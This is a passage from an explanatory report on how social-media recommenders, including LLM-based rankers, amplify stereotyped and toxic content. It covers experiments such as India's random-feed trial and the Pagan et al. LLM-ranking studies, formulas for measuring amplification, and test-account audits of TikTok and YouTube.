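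The boasts convey the stereotype without slurs, and they are more convincing than a hostile commentator would be because the fake women seem to confirm it about themselves. But Greene doesn't establish why people made the videos, or how many views came from recommendations and how many from sharing.

Other reports suggest that the supply is large, but they don't measure this kind of stereotype. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-software company, counted 10,742 videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* describes a rapid rise in AI-generated antisemitic material on the major platforms. *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reports that TikTok and Instagram have begun to remove AI-generated influencers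 that appear to use Black women's content without consent.

Mass production could crowd out other posts even if each video is barely good enough to pass the platform's tests. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that tries each video on a small audience before promoting it. When mass-produced videos tuned to that trial triple the amount of new content, good videos fall to about 7% of the top pool. This toy model's result depends on the assumption that all the added videos pass.

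### A random feed for two million people

The best real usage data on the loop come from India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform, which the paper calls TipTop. The platform showed randomly picked posts to 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept their personalised feeds. To capture attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted political posts that Perspective rated as toxic. This count would have missed most polite stereotypes.

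Over a month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than people with personalised feeds, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. People with personalised feeds viewed 247 posts on average, about 19 of them toxic (7.7%). Those with random feeds viewed 212, of which about 14 were toxic (6.5%), based on the 27% reduction. By this rough calculation, personalisation increased the toxic share of what people saw by a little under a fifth. TipTop had been learning from its users before the experiment began, so a runaway loop should have produced a much larger gap.

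These averages combine opposite effects. Among the users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those with personalised feeds saw 38 in the month, and those with the random feed saw 49% fewer. Among the users who had previously seen the fewest, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13. Personalisation had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them than to people who didn't. This is also a reason to distrust models that assume users accept whatever is recommended. In a simulation in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023), users who chose by taste led the system to recommend less extreme content.

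Tastes barely changed during the month. People with random feeds became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they came across one, and a survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%. These results count against models in which tastes quickly adapt to the feed, although tastes could still drift over several years. They fit the click-counting loop better because it doesn't require tastes to change. TipTop also mixes a few random posts into ordinary feeds, which may have helped to limit the loop.

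The experiment couldn't test the feedback loop through creators. Only 1% of TipTop's users got random feeds, so creators had no reason to change what they made, and both groups saw posts written for users with personalised feeds.

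## What changes when a language model does the ranking

An engagement predictor learns what to show from people's past behaviour. A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can assess a post by its wording. An LLM that chooses or orders the items in a feed is called an LLM ranker. It could detect the threat that the school-run post implies and place the post lower, however many replies it would get. It could also place the post higher, because language models learn associations between groups and traits from their training text.

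### Reading a hundred posts at once

An LLM ranker receives the text of the posts and an instruction, such as "recommend the most informative posts", and returns a list. Whoever writes the instruction can change the ranker's goal by editing a sentence, whereas changing an engagement predictor's goal requires new weights or training data.

An LLM ranker can also compare posts, which X's network can't do when it scores them. With all the candidates in its prompt, an LLM that had already picked seven arrest reports could choose the post about the language class instead of an eighth, though it might not do so without an instruction.

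A drawback of ranking with a language model is that the model's own associations can affect everyone's feed. In Törnberg's annotation experiment, models rated the same content as far less professional when it was written in African American Vernacular English. A ranker with the same bias might treat posts in the dialect as less informative. An engagement predictor's biases depend partly on each user's history, but an LLM ranker without personalisation would apply the same bias to all users.

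### What X and Bluesky have deployed

In October 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, xAI's language model, would take over all ranking on X and process over 100 million posts a day (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026, *Polarization by Default*). X's own description from May 2026 suggests a smaller role. The Grok-based network that ranks the feed still predicts engagement, and it finds embeddings with hash functions, which systems normally use to look up known items, not to interpret sentences. It therefore appears to be an engagement predictor built like a language model. A separate service, Grox, analyzes posts' content to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce X's policies.

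Labels from a language model can still affect the ranking. According to Mick's reading of the December code, Grok's spam check labels posts that fish for replies, and X looks up those labels for the top 200 candidates when it builds a feed.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined such labels in an older version of the code, released in September 2025. In that version, Grok could attach 13 features to each post, including a "slop" score, its political leaning, and whether it was spam, violent or low quality. Filters and the ranking model used some of these features. According to a comment in the code, the political label was for statistics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. None of the 13 feature names refers to stereotypes or social groups.

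The code left this layer off by default, and X didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the layer ran or what counted as "low quality". If Grok gave that label more often to posts in a particular dialect, outsiders couldn't detect that from the code. Storing one label per post means Grok doesn't have to reread the post for every user, but it also means Grok can't compare posts with one another.

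Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, points out that earlier versions of X's code openly favored Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now selects the posts. X may also be moving further from ranking by engagement. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October 2026 that Musk had announced two changes to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The December code that Mick describes still gives points for predicted actions.

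Meta plans something similar. Bekavac and Mayer quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the company is working on merging LLMs with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its adverts.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, uses a language model differently. Its app Attie lets people describe a feed in ordinary words, such as electronic music from people in their network. Jay Graber, Bluesky's chief innovation officer, wrote that a "coding agent" then builds the feed, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that the app runs on Anthropic's Claude and was invite-only when Bluesky unveiled it in March. Graber's description suggests that Claude writes the feed's rules rather than reading and ranking every post. If a resident asks for local news without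 scare stories about asylum seekers and the agent writes a keyword filter, the feed will lose the language-class post along with the school-run post.

### 5,400 rankings by three models

In an experiment published in April 2026, Pagan and colleagues tested three language models that choose posts directly: GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 5,000 posts each from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 randomly chosen posts from one platform and returned the ten it ranked highest.

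The researchers used six prompts. The neutral one said only "Rank these posts." The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate the most engagement, inform people, or provoke debate. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt. In total, the models were given 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000. The paper's abstract describes the 540,000 as "selections", but according to the methods section it is the number of posts in the pools.

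The prompts contained no author names or like counts. They included only the first 200 characters of each post, because full texts would have made them too long and expensive. That limit would cut off the school-run post just before the word "police".

The prompt had a large effect on toxicity, which the researchers measured with the open classifier Detoxify. Posts in the three pools scored about 0.13 out of 1 on average. When the prompt asked for engaging posts, the average for Claude's picks was 0.138 higher than in the pool, roughly double. Gemini's picks were 0.120 higher and GPT-4o Mini's 0.028 higher. When the prompt asked for informative posts, the scores fell by 0.103 for Claude, 0.101 for Gemini and 0.055 for GPT-4o Mini.

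A prompt asking for informative posts would therefore probably exclude the abusive hotel post, but it might let through the school-run post, which contains no toxic words and gives the number of people, the address and the distance from the school.

### Polarised posts, or posts about the news

Under almost every prompt, all three models favoured posts with high polarisation scores. This score was the best single predictor of which posts they picked, although it explained only about 5.5% of the variation on average. Even the neutral prompt, which set no goal, raised the polarisation score of the selected posts by 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

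The polarisation score may mostly measure a post's subject, though. Pagan and colleagues took both the polarisation scores and the topic labels from the same model, for which they cite a paper on classifying tweets by topic. The average polarisation scores for Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82. The shares of posts about "news and social concern" were almost the same, at 44.6%, 77.5% and 82.3%. Both measures also rose by similar amounts in the posts the language models picked. The right-hand column averages the paper's figures for the three platforms.

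| Prompt | Rise in polarisation score | Rise in share of news and social posts |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke debate | 0.231 | 0.246 |
| Neutral | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Engaging | 0.157 | 0.173 |
| Informative | 0.149 | 0.129 |

If the score mainly reflects subject matter, the models favoured posts about public affairs, and the neutral report of the council vote could score as high as the school-run post. This would also explain why asking for informative posts raised the score. News posts are often divisive, so the models may have favoured divisive posts too, but these averages can't separate the two preferences. The experiment is stronger evidence that language models prefer posts about public affairs than that they prefer hostile framing.

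### Whose posts the models chose

For Twitter/X, the researchers also looked at who wrote the chosen posts. They used two small language models to infer each author's gender, political leaning and minority status from profiles and posts, and recorded "unknown" if the models disagreed. The data covered only 279 authors, so a few prolific people could have influenced the results.

On average, left-leaning authors' share rose 9.0 percentage points from the pool, from 17.9% to about 27%, while right-leaning authors' share fell 4.2 points, from 43.4% to about 39%. Right-leaning authors remained the larger group, so these averages don't support the paper's claim that the shift inverts the platform's political composition. The left's gain was largest, at 16.7 points, with the prompt for posts that provoke debate, and it disappeared with the prompt for popular posts. Only the prompt for engaging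 posts gave right-leaning authors a larger share than they had in the pool.

The rankers had no information about who wrote the posts. To find out what drove the rankers' choices, the researchers trained another model to predict them from features of the posts and authors. Polarisation, topic and toxicity contributed most to the predictions, and the authors' traits almost nothing. Rankings can still be skewed between groups of authors if the groups write about different things.

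The results on gender and minority status are exploratory. Women wrote a smaller share of the posts Claude picked than of the pool, and a slightly larger share of the posts the other two models picked. Minority authors' share barely changed, but the researchers couldn't determine minority status for 48.4% of the pool.

### The same test with verified authors

In a follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, politics and other traits in a survey, so the researchers did not have to guess these traits. They kept the six prompts and two of the models from the earlier study, and replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

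The rankers again favoured posts about news and social issues. They also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. The bias towards negative and opinionated language matters more for stereotypes than the bias towards news, because it might place the school-run post above the neutral report of the same vote. But the researchers didn't compare different accounts of the same event.

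A ranker that prefers a topic can end up favoring the age group that writes about it most. News and social issues made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over, but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. If both groups wrote the same number of posts and a ranker picked only news posts, at random, the older group would get about 76% of the places. In the experiment, which included authors of all ages and many other topics, those aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 points.

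The political skew looked different from the one in April. Left-leaning authors were over-represented by 3.8 points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, while centrists were under-represented by 4.9. The April data listed no centrists, so many of them may have been in the "unknown" group, whose share fell by 5.0 points. Both studies may therefore show models under-representing centrists, but their results for right-leaning authors differ.

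All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. After the researchers adjusted for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, the gap remained statistically significant only for Claude. Across all the traits, the same adjustment shrank the typical demographic difference by about a third, so content that correlates with demographics explains part of the skew. The rest may come from aspects of language the researchers didn't measure. These results cover which authors get seen, not how the chosen posts portray Black people.

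When the researchers also gave the rankers like, repost and follower counts, the existing gaps generally widened. With the engaging prompt, these counts accounted for 58% of the demographic skew and the text for 29%. A language model that sees like counts can therefore reproduce the popularity bias of older recommenders. Disclosing the authors' demographic traits as well changed the rankings little, so hiding authors' identities from an LLM ranker would do little to remove the skew.

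### Telling a ranker to demote stereotypes

Pagan and colleagues note in their April paper that many fairness tests of LLM recommenders concern films, music and shopping. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT's recommendations differed between demographic groups. A recommender with such differences may be steering people by stereotype, but the differences don't show whether a ranker favours posts that portray a group as a threat.

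Pagan and colleagues' two experiments also leave that question open. They didn't measure stereotyped framing, vary the group a post was about, or include personalisation, and the models they tested are now old. A direct test could rank the school-run post among the same 99 others many times, replace "asylum seekers" with "student nurses" in half of the trials, and compare how often each version reached the top ten. The same method would work for dialect.

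In the toxicity results, changing one sentence in the prompt made Claude avoid toxic posts instead of favouring them, so instructions might also help with stereotypes. But a ranker can only demote stereotypes it recognises, and language models are worse at detecting implicit stereotypes than explicit ones.

An instruction could also apply too broadly. A ranker told to avoid stereotypes about asylum seekers might push down everything that mentions them, including the language class, an asylum seeker's joke about frightened parents, and replies that challenge the school-run post. A test would have to check that the school-run post falls while these posts and the neutral report keep their places.

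A platform could try this without handing the whole feed to a language model. X already uses Grok to label posts, so it could add a label for framing a group as a threat and lower the scores of posts that receive it. Because X would apply the label post by post, it would miss a feed made up of eight accurate arrest reports.

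## Measures of amplification and the baseline each one needs

Researchers have published several formulas for amplification, but the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of formula.

### One feed and three baselines

Suppose a researcher reads every post about asylum seekers that a resident of the hotel town could have seen last month and finds that 10% are stereotyped. In a newest-first feed of the accounts she follows, the figure would have been 12%. In her ranked feed it was 18%, and among the posts about asylum seekers that she had clicked on before, it was 20%. The simplest measure divides one share by another:

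amplification ratio = share in the ranked feed / share in the baseline

| Baseline | Share stereotyped | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 10% | 1.8 | Is her feed more stereotyped than what people posted? |
| Newest-first feed | 12% | 1.5 | Is it more stereotyped than the same accounts' posts in order of time? |
| Her past clicks | 20% | 0.9 | Is it more stereotyped than what she chose before? |

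A newspaper could accurately report that her feed was 80% more stereotyped than the town's posts, and the platform could accurately reply that it was 10% less stereotyped than her own choices. The ratio of 1.5 comes closest to measuring the effect of ranking. The ratio of 1.8 also includes the effect of whom she follows, and the ratio of 0.9 is affected by any skew in earlier feeds.

None of the three ratios accounts for how many posts about asylum seekers she sees. If the newest-first feed had ten such posts in every 100 and the ranked feed only five, she would see 0.9 stereotyped posts per 100 instead of 1.2. Ranking would have raised the stereotyped share of posts about asylum seekers while reducing the number of stereotyped posts she saw. A study should report both the count and the share.

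A ratio can also make a tiny change look large. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the share but adds only one stereotyped post in every 500. The rise from 12% to 18% multiplies the share by only 1.5 but adds about one stereotyped post in every 17.

Ratios suit yes-or-no labels. For ratings on a scale, researchers often report differences in standard deviations instead, as Milli and colleagues did for Twitter's timelines, but these can't be converted into a percentage increase.

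### Counting what friends posted

Outside researchers rarely know a platform's whole candidate pool, but they can sometimes collect what a user's chosen accounts posted. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, did this for 463 volunteers, mostly by combining a browser extension with data from Twitter. For any type of tweet, they calculated:

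amplification = (fraction of that type shown / fraction of all friends' tweets shown − 1) × 100%

"Friends" here means the accounts a person follows. If the resident's friends post 500 times about asylum seekers and she sees 100 of those posts, the fraction shown is 0.2. If 60 of the 500 are stereotyped and she sees 18 of them, the fraction shown is 0.3. That is 50% higher than 0.2, so amplification is 50%, which is equivalent to the 1.5 in the table.

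By this measure, Twitter amplified toxic and emotionally charged tweets and reduced the visibility of neutral ones. It also roughly doubled the share of tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers. A small refugee charity that posts rarely might therefore gain visibility from ranking, even if toxic posts do too.

The period a study covers is part of its baseline. Bouchaud and colleagues compared two weeks of feeds with two weeks of posts, because comparing each session with only the latest posts would have hidden any effect of Twitter's preference for recent material. Three quarters of the tweets the volunteers saw were less than 12 hours old.

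About 37% of the tweets in the volunteers' feeds came from accounts they didn't follow. Bouchaud and colleagues left these tweets out of the amplification scores because they had no neutral baseline for them. The volunteers hadn't asked to see posts from these accounts, and the pool of such posts is practically all of Twitter. A study with this design would miss the school-run post whenever it reached someone who didn't follow its author.

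The pool is easier to define when the catalogue is fixed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kalra and Daniil (2025) sorted about 5,000 books into 25 themes and divided each theme's share of recommendations by its share of the training data. The theme "Wizarding World" had a high ratio under every algorithm. But a theme's share of the data could mean its share of titles or its share of readers' ratings. If a series accounts for 1% of titles, 5% of ratings and 5% of recommendations, its ratio is 5 by titles and 1 by ratings.

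### Bias disparity

Instead of starting from what was available, a researcher can start from what a group of users chose. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, first calculate a preference ratio, the fraction of a group's choices that fall in one category. They divide it by the category's share of the catalogue to get the group's "bias", which is 1 if the group chooses that category no more often than random picking would. They then repeat the calculation for the group's recommendations and take the relative change:

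bias disparity = (bias in recommendations − bias in past choices) / bias in past choices

The catalogue's share appears in both biases and cancels out, so the result is the relative change in the preference ratio. For the resident, treated as a group of one, it is (0.18 − 0.20) / 0.20 = −0.1. A positive value means the recommender strengthened the group's preference, and a negative value means the recommender weakened it. The measure relies on past choices being a fair record of taste, and it is undefined for a group that never chose the category.

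Tsintzou and colleagues compared bias in users' ratings with bias in their recommendations for action and romance films, using MovieLens ratings from 981 men and 278 women. On a scale where 1 is neutral, the women's bias towards action rose from 0.97 in their ratings to 1.14 in their recommendations, while the men's bias towards romance fell from 0.58 to 0.28. The pattern was much the same with equal numbers of men and women, so the larger number of men doesn't explain it.

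That test used one algorithm, which recommends what a user's nearest neighbours liked. In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) extended it to eight algorithms and found that the choice of algorithm could reverse the result. Two nearest-neighbour methods amplified the majority's preference for action films and pushed women towards these films as well. Two matrix factorisation methods, BiasedMF and SVD++, weakened the preference.

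However, these two were also the least accurate of the eight, scoring 0.20 and 0.17 on a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.62. A recommender that barely reflects anyone's taste will tend to weaken strong preferences, so their results may reflect poor personalisation more than fairness. The study measured film genres rather than how films portray people, and it is useful mainly as early evidence that amplification isn't a fixed property of collaborative filtering.

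### Amplification@k

Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, use a similar comparison for content labels, one user at a time. For a label such as "contains hate speech" and a list of k recommendations:

Amplification@k = (fraction of the top k with the label / fraction of the user's history with the label) − 1

For the resident this is again −0.1, or −10%. The two measures can differ when researchers combine users, because bias disparity pools a group's choices before dividing, whereas Amplification@k divides for each user and then averages. Suppose one resident's history is 5% stereotyped and her recommendations are 10% stereotyped, a change of +100%. For another resident, the share falls from 50% to 45%, a change of −10%. The average is +45%, although the two lists together are as stereotyped as the two histories.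 Averaging individual scores gives great weight to people whose histories contained very little stereotyped content. That may be appropriate if the concern is new exposure, but it doesn't measure total exposure.

The formula divides by zero for people with none of the labelled content in their history. Kovacs and colleagues avoid this by treating each such person's history as if it contained one labelled item. The score then depends on how much else the person has watched. If one of 100 recommendations has the label, someone with 200 films in their history scores about +100% and someone with 20 scores about −80%, even though both went from no labelled films to 1%. A study of stereotypes would do better to report such users separately.

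### Calibration

A list is "calibrated" if its mix of items matches the user's past mix. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, survey 53 papers on this idea, which the researcher Harald Steck named in 2018. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance and 30% action. Most studies measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is a category's share of the history and q its share of the list:

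divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match. With two categories, stereotyped and other, the resident's feed gives 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.18) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.82), or about 0.0013. A feed with 22% stereotyped posts would give about 0.0012. The divergence is almost the same whether the feed is two points below or above her past share, so it can't distinguish amplification from reduction. It also becomes infinite if a category from the history is missing from the list, which Steck prevented by mixing some of the history, typically 1%, into q.

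Aiming for perfect calibration would make this feed worse by raising its stereotyped share from 18% to 20%, twice the share in the pool. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that old preferences may no longer matter and that calibration can reduce variety for someone with a narrow history. They also describe a proposal to combine the user's past mix with a target that experts set for the whole system. A platform could use such a target to pull everyone's feed towards the pool's 10%, though someone would have to justify choosing that number.

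### Users held out of the ranking

Each of these baselines is a reconstruction, but Twitter had a real one. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the newest-first timeline. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a random 4% who had the ranked timeline. They measured reach, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a given set on a given day. A tweet counted if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The formula is:

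amplification = ((ranked users reached + 1) / (4 × held-out users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 corrects for the different group sizes, and the added numbers prevent division by zero. The added numbers also distort the result when audiences are small. If a set of tweets reaches 40 ranked users and 10 held-out users, its reach is proportionally equal, but the formula gives −7%. With 4,000 and 1,000 users, the error is negligible.

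Reach also counts a person once, however many stereotyped posts they see. Suppose everyone sees ten posts about asylum seekers a day, and each post has an independent 18% chance of being stereotyped in the ranked feed and a 12% chance in the newest-first feed shown to held-out users. About 86% of users with the ranked feed and 72% of held-out users would see at least one stereotyped post, so amplification would be 20% by reach, compared with 50% by share of posts. Reach is a good measure of how many people see a framing at all, but a poor measure of how much of it each person sees, such as when eight out of ten posts in a feed are arrest reports.

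Huszár and colleagues applied the formula to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of them, Twitter amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, perhaps partly because the ranked timeline also included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow.

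When the researchers scored politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 to 200 people. In the first party, the audiences never overlap, so the party's reach doubles from 200 to 400. In the second, the audiences start separate but ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people, so the party's reach stays at 200. Ranking could likewise boost individual stereotyped and neutral posts equally, yet show the stereotyped posts as a group to more people.

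Random assignment makes this a stronger design than any comparison with a person's history, but ranking could still affect the held-out users, who followed people with ranked feeds and got suggestions of accounts to follow. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the two groups more alike and that their figures therefore understate the true effect.

The team originally planned to test abusive and hateful tweets as well, but in June 2020 they prioritized politics because better labels from outside sources were available. Even with these labels, their results for news outlets depended on which company's political bias ratings they used. Twitter amplified partisan left outlets by 12% under one set of ratings, about as much as other partisan sources, and by 10.5% under the other, noticeably less than most other categories. Labels for stereotyped framing would be even harder to agree on than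 labels for political bias.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Suppose the researcher uses a detector that finds half of the stereotyped posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the ranked feed, it flags half of the 18% and 5% of the remaining 82%, which is 9% + 4.1% = 13.1%. In the newest-first feed, it flags 6% + 4.4% = 10.4%. The measured ratio is therefore 1.26, while the true ratio is 1.5.

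The ratio shrinks because of the detector's false alarms, not its misses. A detector that found only half of the stereotyped posts but never flagged anything else would report 9% and 6%, and the ratio would still be 1.5. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery that faces the same problem, shows that false alarms dilute a ratio most when what is being counted is rare. If the true shares were 1.8% and 1.2% instead of 18% and 12%, the detector with false alarms would report a ratio of only 1.05. False alarms cancel out of the difference between the two shares, but the difference still shrinks. With true shares of 18% and 12%, it falls from 6 percentage points to 2.7.

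If the researcher knows the error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The formula gives (0.131 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.18 for the ranked feed and 0.12 for the newest-first feed. If the detector makes errors at the same rates in both feeds, the denominator cancels when one result is divided by the other, so the false alarm rate is the only error rate that affects the corrected ratio.

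The formula divides by zero if the detector is no better than guessing, because its detection rate then equals its false alarm rate. It also gives a negative share if the detector flags a smaller proportion of posts than its assumed false alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. This can easily happen by chance when stereotyped posts are rare.

More often, the researcher doesn't know the false alarm rate well enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. In the hotel example, a rate of 1% would give a corrected ratio of 1.3, and 9% would give 2.9. The study therefore recalculated its results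 thousands of times with resampled error rates, so that its margins of error would include this uncertainty. It also resampled whole papers rather than single pairs. A study of feeds should likewise resample whole users, because posts in one person's feed tend to be alike.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when only about one record in a thousand is a true case, almost any false alarm rate makes a count corrected for the detector's errors meaningless. It therefore applied the correction only to reports picked out by a first search, about 78% of which were genuine. A researcher studying stereotypes can similarly start by selecting posts about asylum seekers. If those posts are 1% of a feed and fewer than a fifth of them are stereotyped, stereotyped posts about asylum seekers are less than 0.2% of the feed, and a detector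 run on the whole feed would mostly flag posts that aren't stereotyped. The first selection may miss posts that never name the group.

The correction can make a result worse if the detector behaves differently in the two feeds. Suppose 12% of the posts in each feed are stereotyped, but ranking favours bluntly worded posts, so the detector finds 60% of the stereotyped posts in the ranked feed and 50% in the other. The uncorrected ratio is 1.12. If the researcher assumes the detector finds 50% in both, the corrected ratio is 1.22, further from the true value of 1. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem on platforms, where a model may make more errors on widely seen posts. The remedy is to have people check a sample from each feed, drawn so that posts with more views are more likely to be included.

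### Tests on films and books

Researchers have used these measures mostly on public collections of films and books, which come with users' histories and a complete catalogue. Kovacs and colleagues built two datasets for the purpose. One matches MovieLens ratings of 32,604 films with content warnings from the website Does the Dog Die?, where visitors vote on whether a film contains things like gore or hate speech. The other covers 306,111 works of fan fiction, with warnings derived from their tags.

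For films, recommending the most popular titles amplified warnings the most, but for fan fiction, recommending works at random did. In both datasets, the personalised recommender amplified warnings the least, and its lists generally contained a smaller share of works with warnings than users' histories did. This is some evidence against the assumption that personalisation always makes sensitive content more common. But the personalised film recommender was inaccurate. Only about one in 480 of its top-ten suggestions was a film that the user had rated highly in the test data.

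Missing labels may also have affected the film results. Nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning, and the paper counts these pairs as having no warning when it reports how common warnings are. If its amplification scores are calculated the same way, obscure films will look milder than famous ones. People's histories presumably contain more famous films than a random list does, so a random list could appear to reduce sensitive content just because fewer people had labelled its films.

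The fan fiction warnings include racism and sexism, but the paper averages its results over all warnings and singles out only gore and pornography. A warning for racism also doesn't show whether the story endorses or condemns racism.

*Mirror, Mirror* (Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera, 2025) checked recommendations directly for stereotypes about gender, race and religion, with children in mind. It examined top-ten lists of films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, produced by a wide range of algorithms. Every algorithm frequently recommended stereotyped items, and gender stereotypes appeared in almost every list. No algorithm consistently recommended more stereotyped items than the others. An earlier thesis, Al Nahadi's *Exploring Children's Exposure to Stereotypes via Recommender Systems* (2023), had reported that certain content-based and deep-learning models were more prone to recommending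 them. The 2025 article is the better guide to whether that tendency holds across films and books.

These findings show that stereotypes are present, not that the recommender amplifies them. If 30% of a catalogue contains gender stereotypes, 97% of randomly drawn lists of ten will include at least one such item, so a recommender with no preference among items could still put a stereotype in almost every list. Conversely, an algorithm that triples a stereotype's share from 1% to 3% amplifies it strongly, yet about three quarters of its top-ten lists would contain no example of it.

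## What test accounts have found and what they cannot show

Public film and book collections come with complete catalogues, but Instagram, TikTok and YouTube don't publish theirs. To see what these platforms recommend, outsiders often create accounts, called test accounts or sock puppets, and record what appears. In 2024, researchers at the University of Kent and University College London used test accounts to study misogyny on TikTok, and Tian and Ge used them to study gender-stereotyped content on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart.

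### How to run a test account

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app shows stereotyped videos about asylum seekers to residents of the hotel town. They create several accounts and give each a viewing history, for instance by watching 100 local news videos. They then scroll through each account's feed by a fixed rule, such as watching every video for ten seconds, while software records what the app shows. People or a language model label the recordings, and the researchers compare accounts with different histories.

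Test accounts let researchers choose each account's history, which they can't do with real users, and avoid spying on anyone. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes a study in Kyrgyzstan, where caregivers worried that YouTube steered children towards non-Indigenous content. The researchers used test accounts because the alternative was large-scale surveillance of Kyrgyz children.

Platforms try to detect bots and might show them an unusual feed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) connected its accounts through American residential internet addresses and checked the setup against several bot detectors. The bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day, in sessions of varying length.

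A study also needs a neutral account that scrolls in the same way but has no chosen history, because much of a feed may not be personalised. *AutoLike* (2025) cites research that found TikTok personalised only 30 to 50% of what it delivered. If the neutral account gets as many stereotyped videos as the others, their histories aren't the reason. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a closer control, cloning an account so that both copies share the same history. One clone could then watch the school-run post and the other the neutral report, and any lasting difference between their feeds would probably come from that choice.

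Identical test accounts can get different feeds by chance, so researchers have to repeat each run. In the YouTube gender experiment by Tan and colleagues, the share of political videos varied widely among accounts in the same group. With that much variation, two groups of two accounts would typically differ by about nine percentage points through chance alone. With 80 accounts per group, as in the experiment, the typical difference would be 1.4 points.

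As with the TikTok searches for slurs, the people who label the videos should work blind, in this case without knowing which account received each one.

### 100,000 accounts on YouTube

The largest of these studies is about politics. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) trained 100,000 accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds apiece. The accounts were browsers with a viewing history and were not signed in to Google.

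The researchers estimated each video's slant from the people who had tweeted it. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

With 15 right-wing figures and 5 left-wing ones, the slant is 0.5, which falls in the "right" group. A slant from 0.6 to 1 counts as "very right".

After training, the software recorded each account's home page. It then started a video and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, as autoplay would. The first video on the home page was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. For the very-right accounts, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

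Haroon and colleagues also looked for 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classified as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one of them. The true shares may be higher, because the earlier studies had classified fewer of the channels that appeared at later steps.

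The centrist accounts can serve as a rough baseline. By the paper's totals, about 1.0% of their recommendations came from the listed channels, compared with 1.4% for the very-right accounts and 0.9% for the left ones. A history of very right-wing videos therefore raised the share by about two fifths, from a low starting point. These totals are somewhat lower than the step-by-step percentages imply, so they are better for comparing groups than for judging the overall level.

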